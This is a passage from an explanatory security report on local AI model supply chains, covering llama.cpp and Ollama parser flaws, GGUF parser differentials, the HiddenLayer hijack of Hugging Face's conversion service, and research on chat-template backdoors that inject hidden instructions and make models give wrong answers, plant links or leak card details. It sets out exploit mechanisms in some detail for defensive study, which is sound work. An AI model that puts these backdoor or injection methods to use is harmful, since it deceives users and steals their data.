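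Build b8146 is the earliest that fixes all three vulnerabilities. The maintainers published CVE-2026-33298 last but had fixed it in an earlier build, b7824. A user who installed b7824 in response to that notice would still have CVE-2026-27940.

Even b8146 is now too old. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, by the security firm Cyera, reports ten more flaws in llama.cpp. Cyera could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, so it obtained CVE numbers through the company VulnCheck. When Cyera checked build b9445 on June 1, 2026, five of the ten flaws still had no official fix, including two serious ones in llama.cpp's server program. Cyera published its own patches for those five.

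Some vulnerability database entries are of little practical use. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), from September, covers builds up to b5693, which date from around mid-2025. It describes a file that can trigger an assertion, a self-check that stops the program when it fails, but its severity score of 7.5 is based entirely on the loss of confidential data, which seems wrong for a crash.

Fixes also have to reach every copy of the code, and updating llama.cpp on a laptop doesn't update the copies in other programs. For example, Searchfox, a site for browsing Firefox's source code, shows that the browser includes llama.cpp's parser.

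### Ollama's memory leak

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on a user's own computer or server. It can also quantise an uploaded GGUF file, and Cyera found a way to steal data through that feature, described in *Bleeding Llama* (May 5, 2026). The attacker uploads a file that declares a tensor shape much larger than the tensor's data, then asks Ollama to quantise it. Ollama processes as many numbers as the shape declares, so it reads past the end of the real data and treats the neighbouring memory as weights. The attacker then uses Ollama's feature for publishing models to send the result to their own server.

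The stolen memory can contain other users' prompts, system prompts, and passwords or keys from the server's settings. The attacker needs no password because Ollama does not require one by default.

This flaw, CVE-2026-7482, arose because Ollama did not compare the declared shape with the amount of data, rather than from an integer overflow. The patch adds that comparison before quantisation starts. The official description, given in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), lists every version before 0.17.1 as vulnerable. That article and Cyera both give a severity of 9.1, while SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* gives 9.3, and both scores are in the critical range.

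Cyera estimated that 300,000 Ollama servers were publicly reachable over the internet. Some had presumably already been upgraded, so the number at risk was probably smaller.

Downloading only trusted models does not protect against this attack, because the attacker supplies the file. The server's owner has to upgrade and either keep the server off the public internet or put a login in front of it. Cyera also recommends replacing any passwords and keys that an exposed server held, since they may already have been stolen.

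### The May 2026 mailing-list advisory

Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists six flaws in llama.cpp's C++ and Python readers, but the evidence for them is much weaker. An individual posted the advisory on May 15, 2026, to a mailing list that Openwall only hosts. The poster credits Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, with finding the flaws in an automated audit that same day. The poster also assigned the severity ratings, and none of the six flaws had a CVE number.

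The main flaw, which the poster rates critical, is that llama.cpp checks that the alignment is a power of two but sets no upper limit on it. On 32-bit systems, which few people use to run large language models, rounding up to a multiple of a huge alignment can overflow and make the parser read the wrong part of the file.

The attachment on Openwall argues that 64-bit systems are vulnerable too, but it does the calculation with 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the parser would round up correctly, to a position beyond the end of a small file. Someone who tried a huge alignment reported on Hugging Face that llama.cpp aborted, which is a crash and not a leak. The advisory's sample file cannot settle the matter because it gives the wrong length for the name general.alignment and uses the type code for a floating-point number instead of an integer.

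As of May 21, the list's archive showed no reply from the maintainers. Six days without a reply proves little, especially as Cyera had also failed to complete its disclosure with them. The limit does appear to be missing, and it would be easy to add. But the evidence supports calling this a way to crash the program, at least on ordinary computers, and not a critical flaw.

### When two parsers read the same file differently

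More usefully, the advisory reports that the C++ reader rejects a tensor with more than four dimensions, while the Python reader accepts any number. Another individual's report, Hugging Face's *GGUF Python Reader*, adds that only the C++ reader limits text lengths and array sizes, to about a billion. A 44-byte file could therefore make the Python reader exhaust the computer's memory or loop for a very long time. In the test with the huge alignment, the Python reader opened the file without an error or warning.

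These differences matter when a Python tool inspects a file that llama.cpp will later load. The tool might crash, or it might approve a file that llama.cpp cannot open. A worse outcome is that both programs accept the file but read different weights from it.

Hugging Face's *Proof of Concept*, an undated demonstration by an individual, shows how a duplicate entry in a GGUF file can get past llama.cpp's check. Text in a GGUF file has an explicit length, so it can contain a zero byte, which traditionally marks the end of text in C. llama.cpp compares whole names when it checks for duplicates, but it follows the C convention when it looks up certain important settings. An attacker can therefore add an entry named general.alignment followed by a zero byte and extra letters. The entry passes the duplicate check because its full name is new, but the lookup ignores everything after the zero byte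 and treats it as the real general.alignment.

In the demonstration, the disguised entry came first and set the alignment to 32, while the genuine entry set it to 4,096. llama.cpp used 32 and the Python reader used 4,096. Because the alignment affects where the tensor data begins, the two programs read different bytes as the tensor. When the demonstrator swapped the two entries, both programs used 4,096. The same trick made them read different values for the model's architecture.

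A Python scanner could therefore inspect harmless weights while llama.cpp loaded different weights from the same file. A hash check would pass both times, as it would for the 2023 SafeTensors files that were valid in two formats.

The specification forbids names like the disguised one, so a checker that enforced its rules would reject the file. But those rules do not always match llama.cpp's behaviour. The specification requires the alignment to be a multiple of 8, while llama.cpp requires a power of two. An alignment of 24 therefore meets the specification but fails in llama.cpp, and an alignment of 4 works in llama.cpp but breaks the specification. It is safest to reject a file that breaks either set of rules, then inspect any file that passes, preferably in a sandbox, with the same version of the parser that will load it.

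### Backdoors in the chat template

Even a flawless parser would still pass on the chat template to be run. A language model receives a conversation as one long piece of text, so each time the user sends a message, the template marks which parts come from the user, the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the model). In a GGUF file, the template is usually a program written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so it can also add text of its own.

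Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, built a backdoor into a GGUF file's chat template. The attacker downloads the file, adds fewer than ten lines to the template and republishes it with the weights unchanged. If the user's latest message contains a certain phrase, the template puts a hidden instruction before the system prompt. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template, so testing the model without the phrase does not reveal the backdoor.

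The researchers tried this on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, and with and without the phrase. In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, with 500 questions per condition. In three others, it was to include the attacker's web link in plain view, inside a hidden comment or in encoded form.

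| Average result | Original template, no phrase | Altered template, with phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 15% |
| Attacker's link, in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's link, in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's link, encoded | 0% | 67% |

On its own, either the phrase or the altered template changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Once the backdoor was triggered, accuracy varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 68% correctly. The attack worked about equally well in llama.cpp, Ollama and two other programs for running models, because all of them run the template first.

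An AI agent can do more damage because it also uses tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether attackers can take over agents, the backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 61% of cases with Mistral 8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Qwen3-8B's long reasoning, which often ran out of space or dealt only with the user's task, rather than to refusals.

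The defences the researchers tried mostly failed because they are designed for malicious text in emails, web pages and tool descriptions, not in the template. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral 8B from 83% to 36%, but it stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the checkout, then completed the purchase normally.

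In the tests on questions and links, the researchers added the phrase to the prompts, so the results show what happens once a user types it but not how often real users would.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design. Its template adds a hidden instruction to every conversation, telling the model to give a particular label to any text that contains a certain word or sentence. The model itself has to detect this trigger. The researchers tested six open models on five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and identifying spam.

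Their success rates include texts that a model with the original template would also have given the chosen label. These make up half the texts in a task with two labels and a sixth in a task with six. With a trigger word, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's label between 94% and 100% of the time in four tasks, but only 36% in the fifth, which had six labels. Mistral Small reached 100% on film reviews but 17% on the six-label task, no better than with the original template. Adding the instruction every time can also make the attack noticeable, as when Mistral Small's accuracy on ordinary text messages in the spam task fell from 77% to 52%.

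Wang and colleagues also report success rates above 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used these models through online services and could not change the templates, so they put the instruction directly into the system prompt. These tests show that the models follow such an instruction, but they don't show that an attacker could deliver one.

### Finding and removing a bad template

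Both teams report that Hugging Face's scanners missed their altered templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several files and show a completed scan of one, with no warnings. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and the templates contained only ordinary conditions and text.

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates, five times each. It flagged them in 15 of the 200 attempts and never flagged an unaltered one. A newer model might do better, but the team tried only GPT-4o for this task.

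When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. This review is hard for users who don't know that the file contains a template or that the template is a program.

In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, let a template run any code. Version 0.2.72 fixed it, but patching a program and restricting what a template can do to the computer do not stop the template from adding text to the prompt, because that is a template's job.

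A better defence is to extract the template and compare it with the one in the developer's repository. Quantisation changes the weights but does not require changing the template, so the template is one of the easiest parts of a conversion to check. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool for this comparison, but they worry that a platform that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms, because organisations often customise templates for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions. A user with one model, though, can easily read a few changed lines. A platform may also be able to review each distinct template once, since in April 2026 the Hub held more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates.

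The researchers also suggest scanning for templates that test the user's words and then insert a system instruction. They acknowledge that an attacker could disguise this pattern, for example by encoding the phrase. The scan would probably also miss the templates made by Wang and colleagues, which do not test the user's words.

Heron's user can avoid the volunteer's template by copying the developer's template into a separate file and setting llama.cpp's server to use it. The template has to match the user's version of Heron, since a model performs worse when the template's markers differ from those used in its training.

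## Tools that convert one model format into another

The volunteer who made Heron's GGUF file had to open the developer's checkpoint first. A converter often reads files from strangers, so running one carries the same risks as running any program that loads a model. People then trust the converted file, often more than the original, because many convert models to get a safer format. An attacker can therefore use a converter to take over the computer that runs it, or to change the weights in the file it writes.

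### The hijack of Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face runs a free web service that converts pickle checkpoints to SafeTensors. At the time of the hijack, a user could enter the name of anyone's public repository, and the service would download and convert its pytorch_model.bin file. It then used an official account named SFconvertbot to open a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or reject. A typical one, Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, tells the owner that the new file is "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it". That is true of the format, but someone could still have changed the weights.

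Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (February 2024) reported that Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz, of the AI security firm HiddenLayer, had found a way to compromise Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service. Their HiddenLayer report, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, shows that they needed only a malicious model of the kind the service converts.

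The service opened checkpoints with an unrestricted torch.load, which runs any instructions a pickle contains. Trail of Bits (2023) had reported this weakness a year earlier. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning to its script, and the wording in a later copy invites people who don't trust a file to use the web service instead. This protects their own computers but sends the most suspicious files to a shared machine.

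Wickens and Schulz began with a local copy of Hugging Face's conversion service and a small image model that contained a harmless command. The command ran, but the converter then stopped because the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. The model's code ran in the same Python process as the size check, so the researchers had it replace the checking function with an unrelated one that joins two file names and never reports a problem. The conversion then succeeded on their copy and later on the live service.

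The service ran in a container, an environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine. The bot's access token, which works like a password, was stored there as a setting that any code in the container could read. The container also had internet access, which the researchers confirmed by making the live service contact a web address they controlled. An attacker could have sent the token out and used it to open pull requests on any repository, posing as the official bot. HiddenLayer says it did not take the token and stopped once it had confirmed its findings. It told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing.

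The researchers then tested whether an attacker's changes would last from one conversion to the next, using their own application on Hugging Face's platform, built with the same web toolkit as the service. They replaced one of its functions, reloaded the page and found the replacement still in place. The live service probably behaved the same way, though they did not try it there. If so, an attacker could have used one malicious model to replace the function that saves converted files, and so altered every model that other people converted afterwards. The attacker could also have stolen the tokens of users who converted private repositories.

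By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions on the site. HiddenLayer checked the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, and found that those whose owners had accepted a change from the bot had 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. These figures measure how far an attack could have spread, but nobody has shown that one took place. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model it used as an example, though it wondered whether someone had compromised the service before. Owners would have struggled to notice tampering, because nobody can review a change to millions of numbers by reading it.

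Hugging Face's container protected the company's other servers, but it could not protect the token or other people's models because they were inside the container with the attacker's code.

### What changed afterwards

An earlier version of Hugging Face's conversion code calls torch.load without restrictions, and a later version sets weights_only to True. The later code would block the HiddenLayer attack, which relied on the pickle calling functions chosen by the attacker. Hugging Face kept the service open, and its staff were still updating the script about three years after the project began, according to the file history.

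The later script still opens the checkpoint, checks the result and uploads it with the token in one process, so another flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, like the two Ji'an Zhou found, could expose the token again.

Untrusted code can switch off any check that runs in the same process. The service checked the new file's size, then reloaded it and compared its tensors with those in memory, but the attacker's code could have replaced both checks. Splitting the job between two containers is safer. The first has no token or network access, and it opens the pickle and writes a SafeTensors file. The second holds the token, reads the SafeTensors file with a strict reader and uploads it. Because the second container never opens the pickle, the attacker's code never runs where the token is held.

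### The convert_config flaws in Transformers

The Transformers source code includes dozens of scripts for importing models from other projects. In December 2025, the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme run by the security company Trend Micro, disclosed flaws in the scripts for three speech models: SEW (CVE-2025-14926), SEW-D (CVE-2025-14927) and HuBERT (CVE-2025-14928). In each script, a function named convert_config ran text from the checkpoint as Python code without checking it properly, so anyone who converted a malicious checkpoint would run the attacker's commands.

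The Zero Day Initiative (2025) reports that it submitted its findings to a bug bounty programme on October 14, 2025. The vendor rejected them on November 12, and the Initiative published them on December 18 without a fix.

The flaws still seem to be unfixed. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-14927 transformers* (2025), which tracks the SEW-D flaw, was still open in August 2026 and named no fixed version. Snyk's *transformers@5.2.0 vulnerabilities* lists the convert_config flaws as affecting every version of the library and says the maintainers rejected the reports, in one case as outside the scope of their bounty programme. In spring 2026 the bounty site huntr received more than twenty further reports about Transformers' conversion scripts, including one about the SEW script. Huntr's *huggingface / transformers* marks them as "informative", as duplicates or as closed by the people who sent them.

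Most users of Transformers are probably not exposed, however. According to Miggo's *CVE-2024-11392*, Hugging Face responded to an earlier converter flaw by leaving these scripts out of the packages that people install, starting with version 4.48.0. A copy of Hugging Face's release program shows that it deletes every Python file in the models folder whose name begins with "convert" before each release. According to a comment in the code, such scripts often have to open insecure formats such as pickle, which sets off security scanners.

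The vulnerability databases do not reflect this. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-214* (2025) lists every package up to 4.57.0 as affected by the SEW flaw, though packages from 4.48.0 onwards should not contain the script. The people at risk are those who download the source code to convert a model, and a scanner that checks only installed packages may miss their copy of the script.

Hugging Face has a reasonable argument for giving these reports low priority. A script that opens pickles is already unsafe to use on a stranger's file, and removing one dangerous function call would not change that. But the flaws are worth fixing, because convert_config could still put someone at risk even if they had taken care to load the pickle safely.

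### How to isolate a conversion

Until someone fixes the scripts, users have to limit what a malicious checkpoint can reach. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-14928* advises converting only trusted checkpoints or, failing that, isolating the job, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-14926* also recommends isolation. Removing credentials and cutting off the network help here as they do when loading a model, but a conversion needs other precautions too:

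| Precaution | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Keep passwords, keys and tokens out of the container | Code in the model stealing them |
| Turn off the network | Code sending data out or downloading more code |
| Use a fresh container for each job and delete it afterwards | One model affecting the next conversion |
| Make the original file read-only | Code altering the file that a checker will later use for comparison |
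| Fix the exact versions of the converter and its libraries | An unnoticed update changing the result |

For Heron, the volunteer would download the checkpoint and record its revision and the hash of each file. They would then start a container with the converter already installed, the checkpoint in a read-only folder, an empty folder for the output and no network access. Limits on memory, disk space and running time would stop a malformed file from tying up the computer. Once the converter finished, the volunteer would copy out the one file they expected, delete the container and upload the file from outside it.

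Some converters fail without a network because they try to download a tokenizer or code. The volunteer should then download the missing file separately and record it, since it is also an input to the conversion. Deleting the container also removes any unapproved code that Transformers has left on the disk, which is the problem the CERT Coordination Center described.

A converter pinned to an old version keeps that version's security flaws, so the volunteer should still update it, but deliberately and between jobs. For a suspicious file, a virtual machine is a better choice than a container because it has its own operating system kernel instead of sharing the host's.

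A converted file can still contain the wrong weights. Code in a malicious pickle can write arbitrary weights into the new file, and the converter itself can have bugs. Users of Hugging Face's conversion service have posted complaints with titles such as "PR was sent with missing weight".

### Comparing the files tensor by tensor

Some conversions are lossless, meaning they keep every weight exactly. Converting a model from pickle to SafeTensors is normally lossless, and so is converting it from SafeTensors to GGUF with the same number type. A separate program can check these conversions by reading both files, matching up their tensors and comparing the bytes. If the original is a pickle, this program should use PyTorch's restricted loader and run in its own container.

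Matching the tensors takes some work because converters often rename them. For example, `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` in a typical Hugging Face checkpoint becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in GGUF. GGUF also lists a tensor's dimensions in the opposite order, so a shape of 2 × 4 appears as 4 × 2 even when the bytes are identical. Some converters also rearrange a tensor's rows because the program that will run the model needs them in a different order. Others merge tensors, for example by stacking the query, key and value tensors used in attention into one.

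Many language models use the same tensor to encode input words and to predict output words, and a pickle file can give that tensor two names. SafeTensors does not allow overlapping data, so the later version of Hugging Face's conversion script keeps one name and records the other in the file's metadata. The earlier version dropped the extra name without recording it. A checker that requires every original name will therefore raise false alarms, but ignoring missing names may cause it to overlook a lost tensor.

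The script's own checks can also miss lost tensors. The script compares tensors only after removing those it treats as duplicates, so the comparison would not detect one removed by mistake. In the later version, the size check stops the conversion only if the new file is more than 1% larger than the old one, so it would not catch a file that is smaller because it lost tensors.

Converting between number types can lose information even when both types use 16 bits. The bfloat16 type covers a much wider range than float16 but has fewer digits of precision. The number 65,536 fits in bfloat16 but is too large for float16, where it becomes infinity. The number 1.0009765625 fits exactly in float16 but rounds to 1 in bfloat16. Both types convert to float32 without loss.

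When a conversion rounds the weights, the checker can apply the same rounding to the original and then require an exact match. Some tools accept small differences instead. The comparison program in MaxText, a Google library for training language models, checks each tensor's shape and then whether its values agree within a chosen tolerance. This catches most bugs, but an attacker could make deliberate changes small enough to pass, so an exact match is better wherever the rounding rule is known.

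For lossless conversions, it is also better to compare bytes than numbers. Numeric comparison treats 0 and −0 as equal although their bytes differ, and it treats the value "not a number" as different from itself.

### A small example

Suppose a tiny model has four tensors with 18 numbers between them, plus a fifth name, "output", that refers to the same memory as "embed". A converter renames "embed" and stacks the three attention tensors into one tensor with six rows and two columns. The checker works from this list:

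| Original tensor | Its numbers | Where they should be in the new file |
|---|---|---|
| embed (3 × 2) | 20 to 25 | token_embd, all three rows |
| output | Shared with embed | No separate tensor, but a note to use token_embd |
| query (2 × 2) | 1 to 4 | attn_qkv, rows 1 and 2 |
| key (2 × 2) | 5 to 8 | attn_qkv, rows 3 and 4 |
| value (2 × 2) | 9 to 12 | attn_qkv, rows 5 and 6 |

The checker compares each group of rows with its original. It then confirms that it has used all five original names and all 18 numbers in the new file. An extra tensor would fail this test even if all the others were correct.

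If the converter stacks the tensors in the wrong order, with value before key, attn_qkv still has six rows and two columns, its numbers still add up to 78, and the file is the same size. But rows 3 and 4 contain 9 to 12 instead of 5 to 8, so the checker's comparison fails.

The check works only if the checker's list is right. If its programmer copied the order from the converter's code, the checker would repeat any mistake in that code and approve the file. Writing the list from the two formats' documentation is safer. Running the same few prompts through both versions of the model is a useful extra test, because a model with its key and value tensors swapped would produce nonsense.

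The comparison covers only the tensors. The tokenizer, chat template and other metadata still need checking, since a converter copies or rewrites them separately.

### Repeating a published conversion

Another way to check a conversion is to run the same converter again and see whether it produces the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reported in October 2026 that this had worked for a GGUF version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. A volunteer had published the GGUF file in float16, without quantisation. The researchers took the developer's SafeTensors checkpoint at a fixed revision and converted it twice on a different machine from the volunteer's, using the llama.cpp release the volunteer had named, b3772. Both results matched the published file bit for bit.

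They also tried a much newer release, b10448, which produced identical tensor data but different metadata, so the hash of the whole file no longer matched. A user who compared only that hash might have suspected tampering even though the weights were the same. Hashing the tensor data separately avoids this false alarm, but the user should still read the metadata differences, since an attacker could have put a malicious chat template there.

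The researchers repeated this step for only one repository, so nobody knows how often it would work for others. It may well work for many of them, because this kind of conversion mostly copies, rearranges and rounds numbers, which different computers usually do identically. Quantisation involves more complicated arithmetic and is harder to reproduce.

If the volunteer altered Heron's weights after converting them, either repeating the conversion or comparing the tensors with the originals would reveal it. But if the converter itself has a bug or a backdoor, running it again will produce the same faulty file, and only the comparison with the original tensors can reveal the fault.

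The volunteer can make the conversion much easier to repeat by naming the exact converter release. Someone using that release needs only the 140-gigabyte checkpoint and the hash of the volunteer's 16-bit file. With a different release, they may also have to download the volunteer's file, another 140 gigabytes, to compare the tensors.

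## Model repositories, release archives and malware scanners

Even if the volunteer's conversion of Heron is exact and easy to repeat, the laptop's owner still has to receive that particular file. They request it by name, and the file stored under that name can change. The program that will open it usually arrives in an archive, which brings other risks. Hosting sites scan much of this material for malware, but the scanners miss some attacks and raise many false alarms.

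### From a name to a file

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the account and the repository, as in volunteer/Heron-GGUF. Each repository uses Git, a version-control system that saves each version as a commit with a 40-character identifier. A branch is a movable name for the latest commit in a line of work, and the usual one is called main. A tag, such as v1.0, names one commit, but the owner can normally move it to another.

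According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the download function fetches the latest version on main unless the user specifies a branch, tag or commit. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, which describes how programs store downloaded models, shows how they then find a file:

1. The program looks up main in a small text file, which contains a commit identifier.
2. It opens the folder for that commit, which lists the files in that version.
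3. It follows a link from the file's ordinary name to the stored data, which has a hash as its name.

The page's example has two commits of a small language model. Their README files differ, but both commits link to the same 321-megabyte weights file.

If the volunteer uploads a new file, main will point to a new commit. Two people who run the same line of code on different days can therefore get different weights without warning.

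A commit identifier cannot move in this way because Git computes it from the commit's contents, including the hashes of its files. For a large file, Git stores a short pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so any change to the weights changes the pointer and therefore the commit identifier. Most commit identifiers use SHA-1, an older hash method. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Users can avoid relying on SHA-1, or on the site's own checks, by computing the SHA-256 hash of the weights file after downloading it. They should also give the commit identifier in full, since the cache treats anything shorter than 40 characters as the name of a branch or tag.

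### Abandoned account names

The account name in a model's identifier can pass to a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone else could register the same name and recreate its repositories. Both work for Unit 42, so this is a vendor's study, but they demonstrated the problem on two large commercial platforms.

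If a model's owner deletes their account, downloads fail until an attacker registers the account name, so users may notice. The attack is harder to notice if the owner first transfers the model to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and existing programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model replaces the redirect with no interruption for users.

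The researchers found that Google's Vertex AI catalogue listed models whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names an attacker could register.

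Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. In September 2025, the pair wrote that the wider risk remained.

Pinning the commit stops this attack. A new owner who takes over the name cannot produce different files with the old commit identifier, so the download fails. The download also fails if the original is no longer available, so the researchers recommend that organisations keep their own copy of any model they depend on.

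### The fake Privacy Filter

An attacker can also register a new name that resembles a trusted one. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information from text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter had copied its description, and that Hugging Face later disabled access to the repository.

HiddenLayer found malicious code in the Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter on May 7. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's instructions differed from OpenAI's only in telling users to run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

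The loader script printed fake training output, then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`. The function turned off the test that confirms a website's identity, fetched a command from a public text-sharing page and ran it in a hidden window. It did not check any file. The command downloaded more programs, the last of which stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows; on macOS and Linux the script failed without an error message.

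Pinning a commit would not have protected someone who had chosen this repository. The script would have stayed the same, but the attacker could still have changed the command on the text-sharing page. The final malware was never in the repository, so a scanner could not have found it there. The format of the weights made no difference, because users ran the script themselves.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake and weaker evidence that the downloads were. Neither number measures how many people ran the script.

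HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account. Most of these repositories had names like those of popular GGUF conversions. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

Someone who read loader.py before running it could have seen that it fetched and ran a command, but a hosting site cannot rely on people to read every script. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code from five model-sharing sites in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*.

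### What can go wrong when unpacking an archive

A release archive packs several files into one, usually as a zip or compressed tar file. Developers often distribute programs this way, and some model formats are archives too, including NeMo's format and PyTorch's usual format.

An archive stores a path for each file, and the unpacking program creates the file at that path. In a path, ".." means the folder above. Suppose Ana unpacks an archive in /home/ana/models/heron, and one of its files has the path ../../.bashrc. A program that doesn't check paths would write to /home/ana/.bashrc. On many Linux systems, the commands in that file run whenever she opens a terminal. An attacker can get the same result by including a link to an outside folder, followed by a file whose path goes through the link.

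The security vendor Protect AI scans models for Hugging Face and has added a check for this attack. Its *4M Models Scanned* explains that such flaws often only stop a program from working, but they can let an attacker run code by overwriting a file that the computer runs automatically. A safe unpacking program works out where each file would end up, refuses any location outside the chosen folder, and applies the same rule to links. Python's tar module has done this by default since version 3.14.

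Archives can also expand far beyond their packed size. The usual zip compression can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte archive could unpack to 10 gigabytes. Archives nested inside other archives can expand even more. The unpacking program should count the bytes as it writes them and stop at a limit, because an attacker can falsify the sizes listed in the archive. Trained weights compress poorly, so an archive of weights that grows a hundredfold is suspicious.

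### The xz backdoor

An archive can unpack safely and still contain something missing from the project's public source code. The best-known case is xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained its maintainer's trust and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, this person released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor.

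Jia Tan hid the harmful code in compressed test files in the public repository, where it did nothing by itself. The release archives contained an altered build script that extracted the code and added it to the library. That script was not in the repository, so people who reviewed the source there could not see how the attack began. On some Linux systems the backdoor reached the program that handles remote logins, where it could let the attacker run commands.

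Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on March 29, 2024, before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux releases.

Neither a hash check nor a signature check would have caught the backdoor, because the altered archive was the official one and Jia Tan had signed it. Comparing the unpacked archive with the repository would have shown the extra script, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a reviewer would have had to know which differences were normal.

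### Why repacking changes the hash

Two archives can contain identical files but have different hashes. A tar archive records the order, owner and modification time of each file, and different compression programs can turn the same data into different bytes.

On January 30, 2023, the hashes of GitHub's source archives changed. GitHub creates these archives when users request them, and an update to Git had changed the code that compressed them. The files inside were the same, but automated builds that had recorded the old hashes stopped working, and GitHub reversed the change the same day. Projects can also announce harmless packaging changes in advance. The notes for one llama.cpp build, in NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b7400*, included a warning that the Linux downloads would soon switch from zip to compressed tar.

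Hashing each unpacked file avoids these false alarms, but the user must first unpack the archive safely. Using an archive that the developer uploaded is simpler, because GitHub stores that file instead of regenerating it.

### What GitHub releases can prove

GitHub computes a SHA-256 hash whenever a developer uploads a release file, according to GitHub's *Releases now expose digests for release assets* (2025). Nobody can edit that hash afterwards. Developers can also turn on immutable releases, described in GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025). After publication, nobody can add, change or delete files in such a release, or move its tag to another commit. GitHub also issues a signed statement that lets users check the files.

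This statement confirms that the files belong to the release. It does not show how they were made, as a programmer's blog post, *Automating Immutable GitHub Releases with Build Provenance*, points out. To show that, the developer needs a signed build statement, which links a program to its source code and to the automated job that compiled it. For example, a successful check in one small project's instructions, ShieldNet-360's *Verifying releases*, prints the source repository, the build job and the commit.

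If Linux distributors had required a build statement for xz, Jia Tan would have had to put the altered script in the public repository or make the public build job add it. Other programmers might have noticed it there, although nobody had noticed the harmful test files.

llama.cpp and Ollama both publish ready-made programs on GitHub, so each newly uploaded file gets a SHA-256 hash. That hash reveals a damaged download or a copy that a mirror site has altered. It does not connect the program to its source. Debian's *release.yml*, a copy of llama.cpp's build instructions, shows the commands that fetch and compile the code, but anyone could publish those instructions alongside a program made in some other way.

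A user can look for a build statement by running `gh attestation verify` in GitHub's command-line tool with the downloaded file and the project's repository. If the tool finds none for that build of llama.cpp or Ollama, the user has to trust the uploader or compile the program from source.

### How a scanner reads a file without running it

A static scanner examines a file's contents without executing them. For a pickle, it identifies the Python functions that the loading instructions would import and checks their names against a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions, and Fickling uses a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list. All three would normally flag a file that imports a function for running system commands.

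A function's name often isn't enough to identify an attack. Attackers use Python's getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, but many ordinary image models use it too. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights is not always malicious. The site therefore also uses a scanner from JFrog that analyses what the code would do.

Hugging Face also runs an antivirus program on every file at each commit. According to its *Malware Scanning*, a file with no result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The absence of a warning therefore doesn't mean that the file passed a scan.

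### What large scans found

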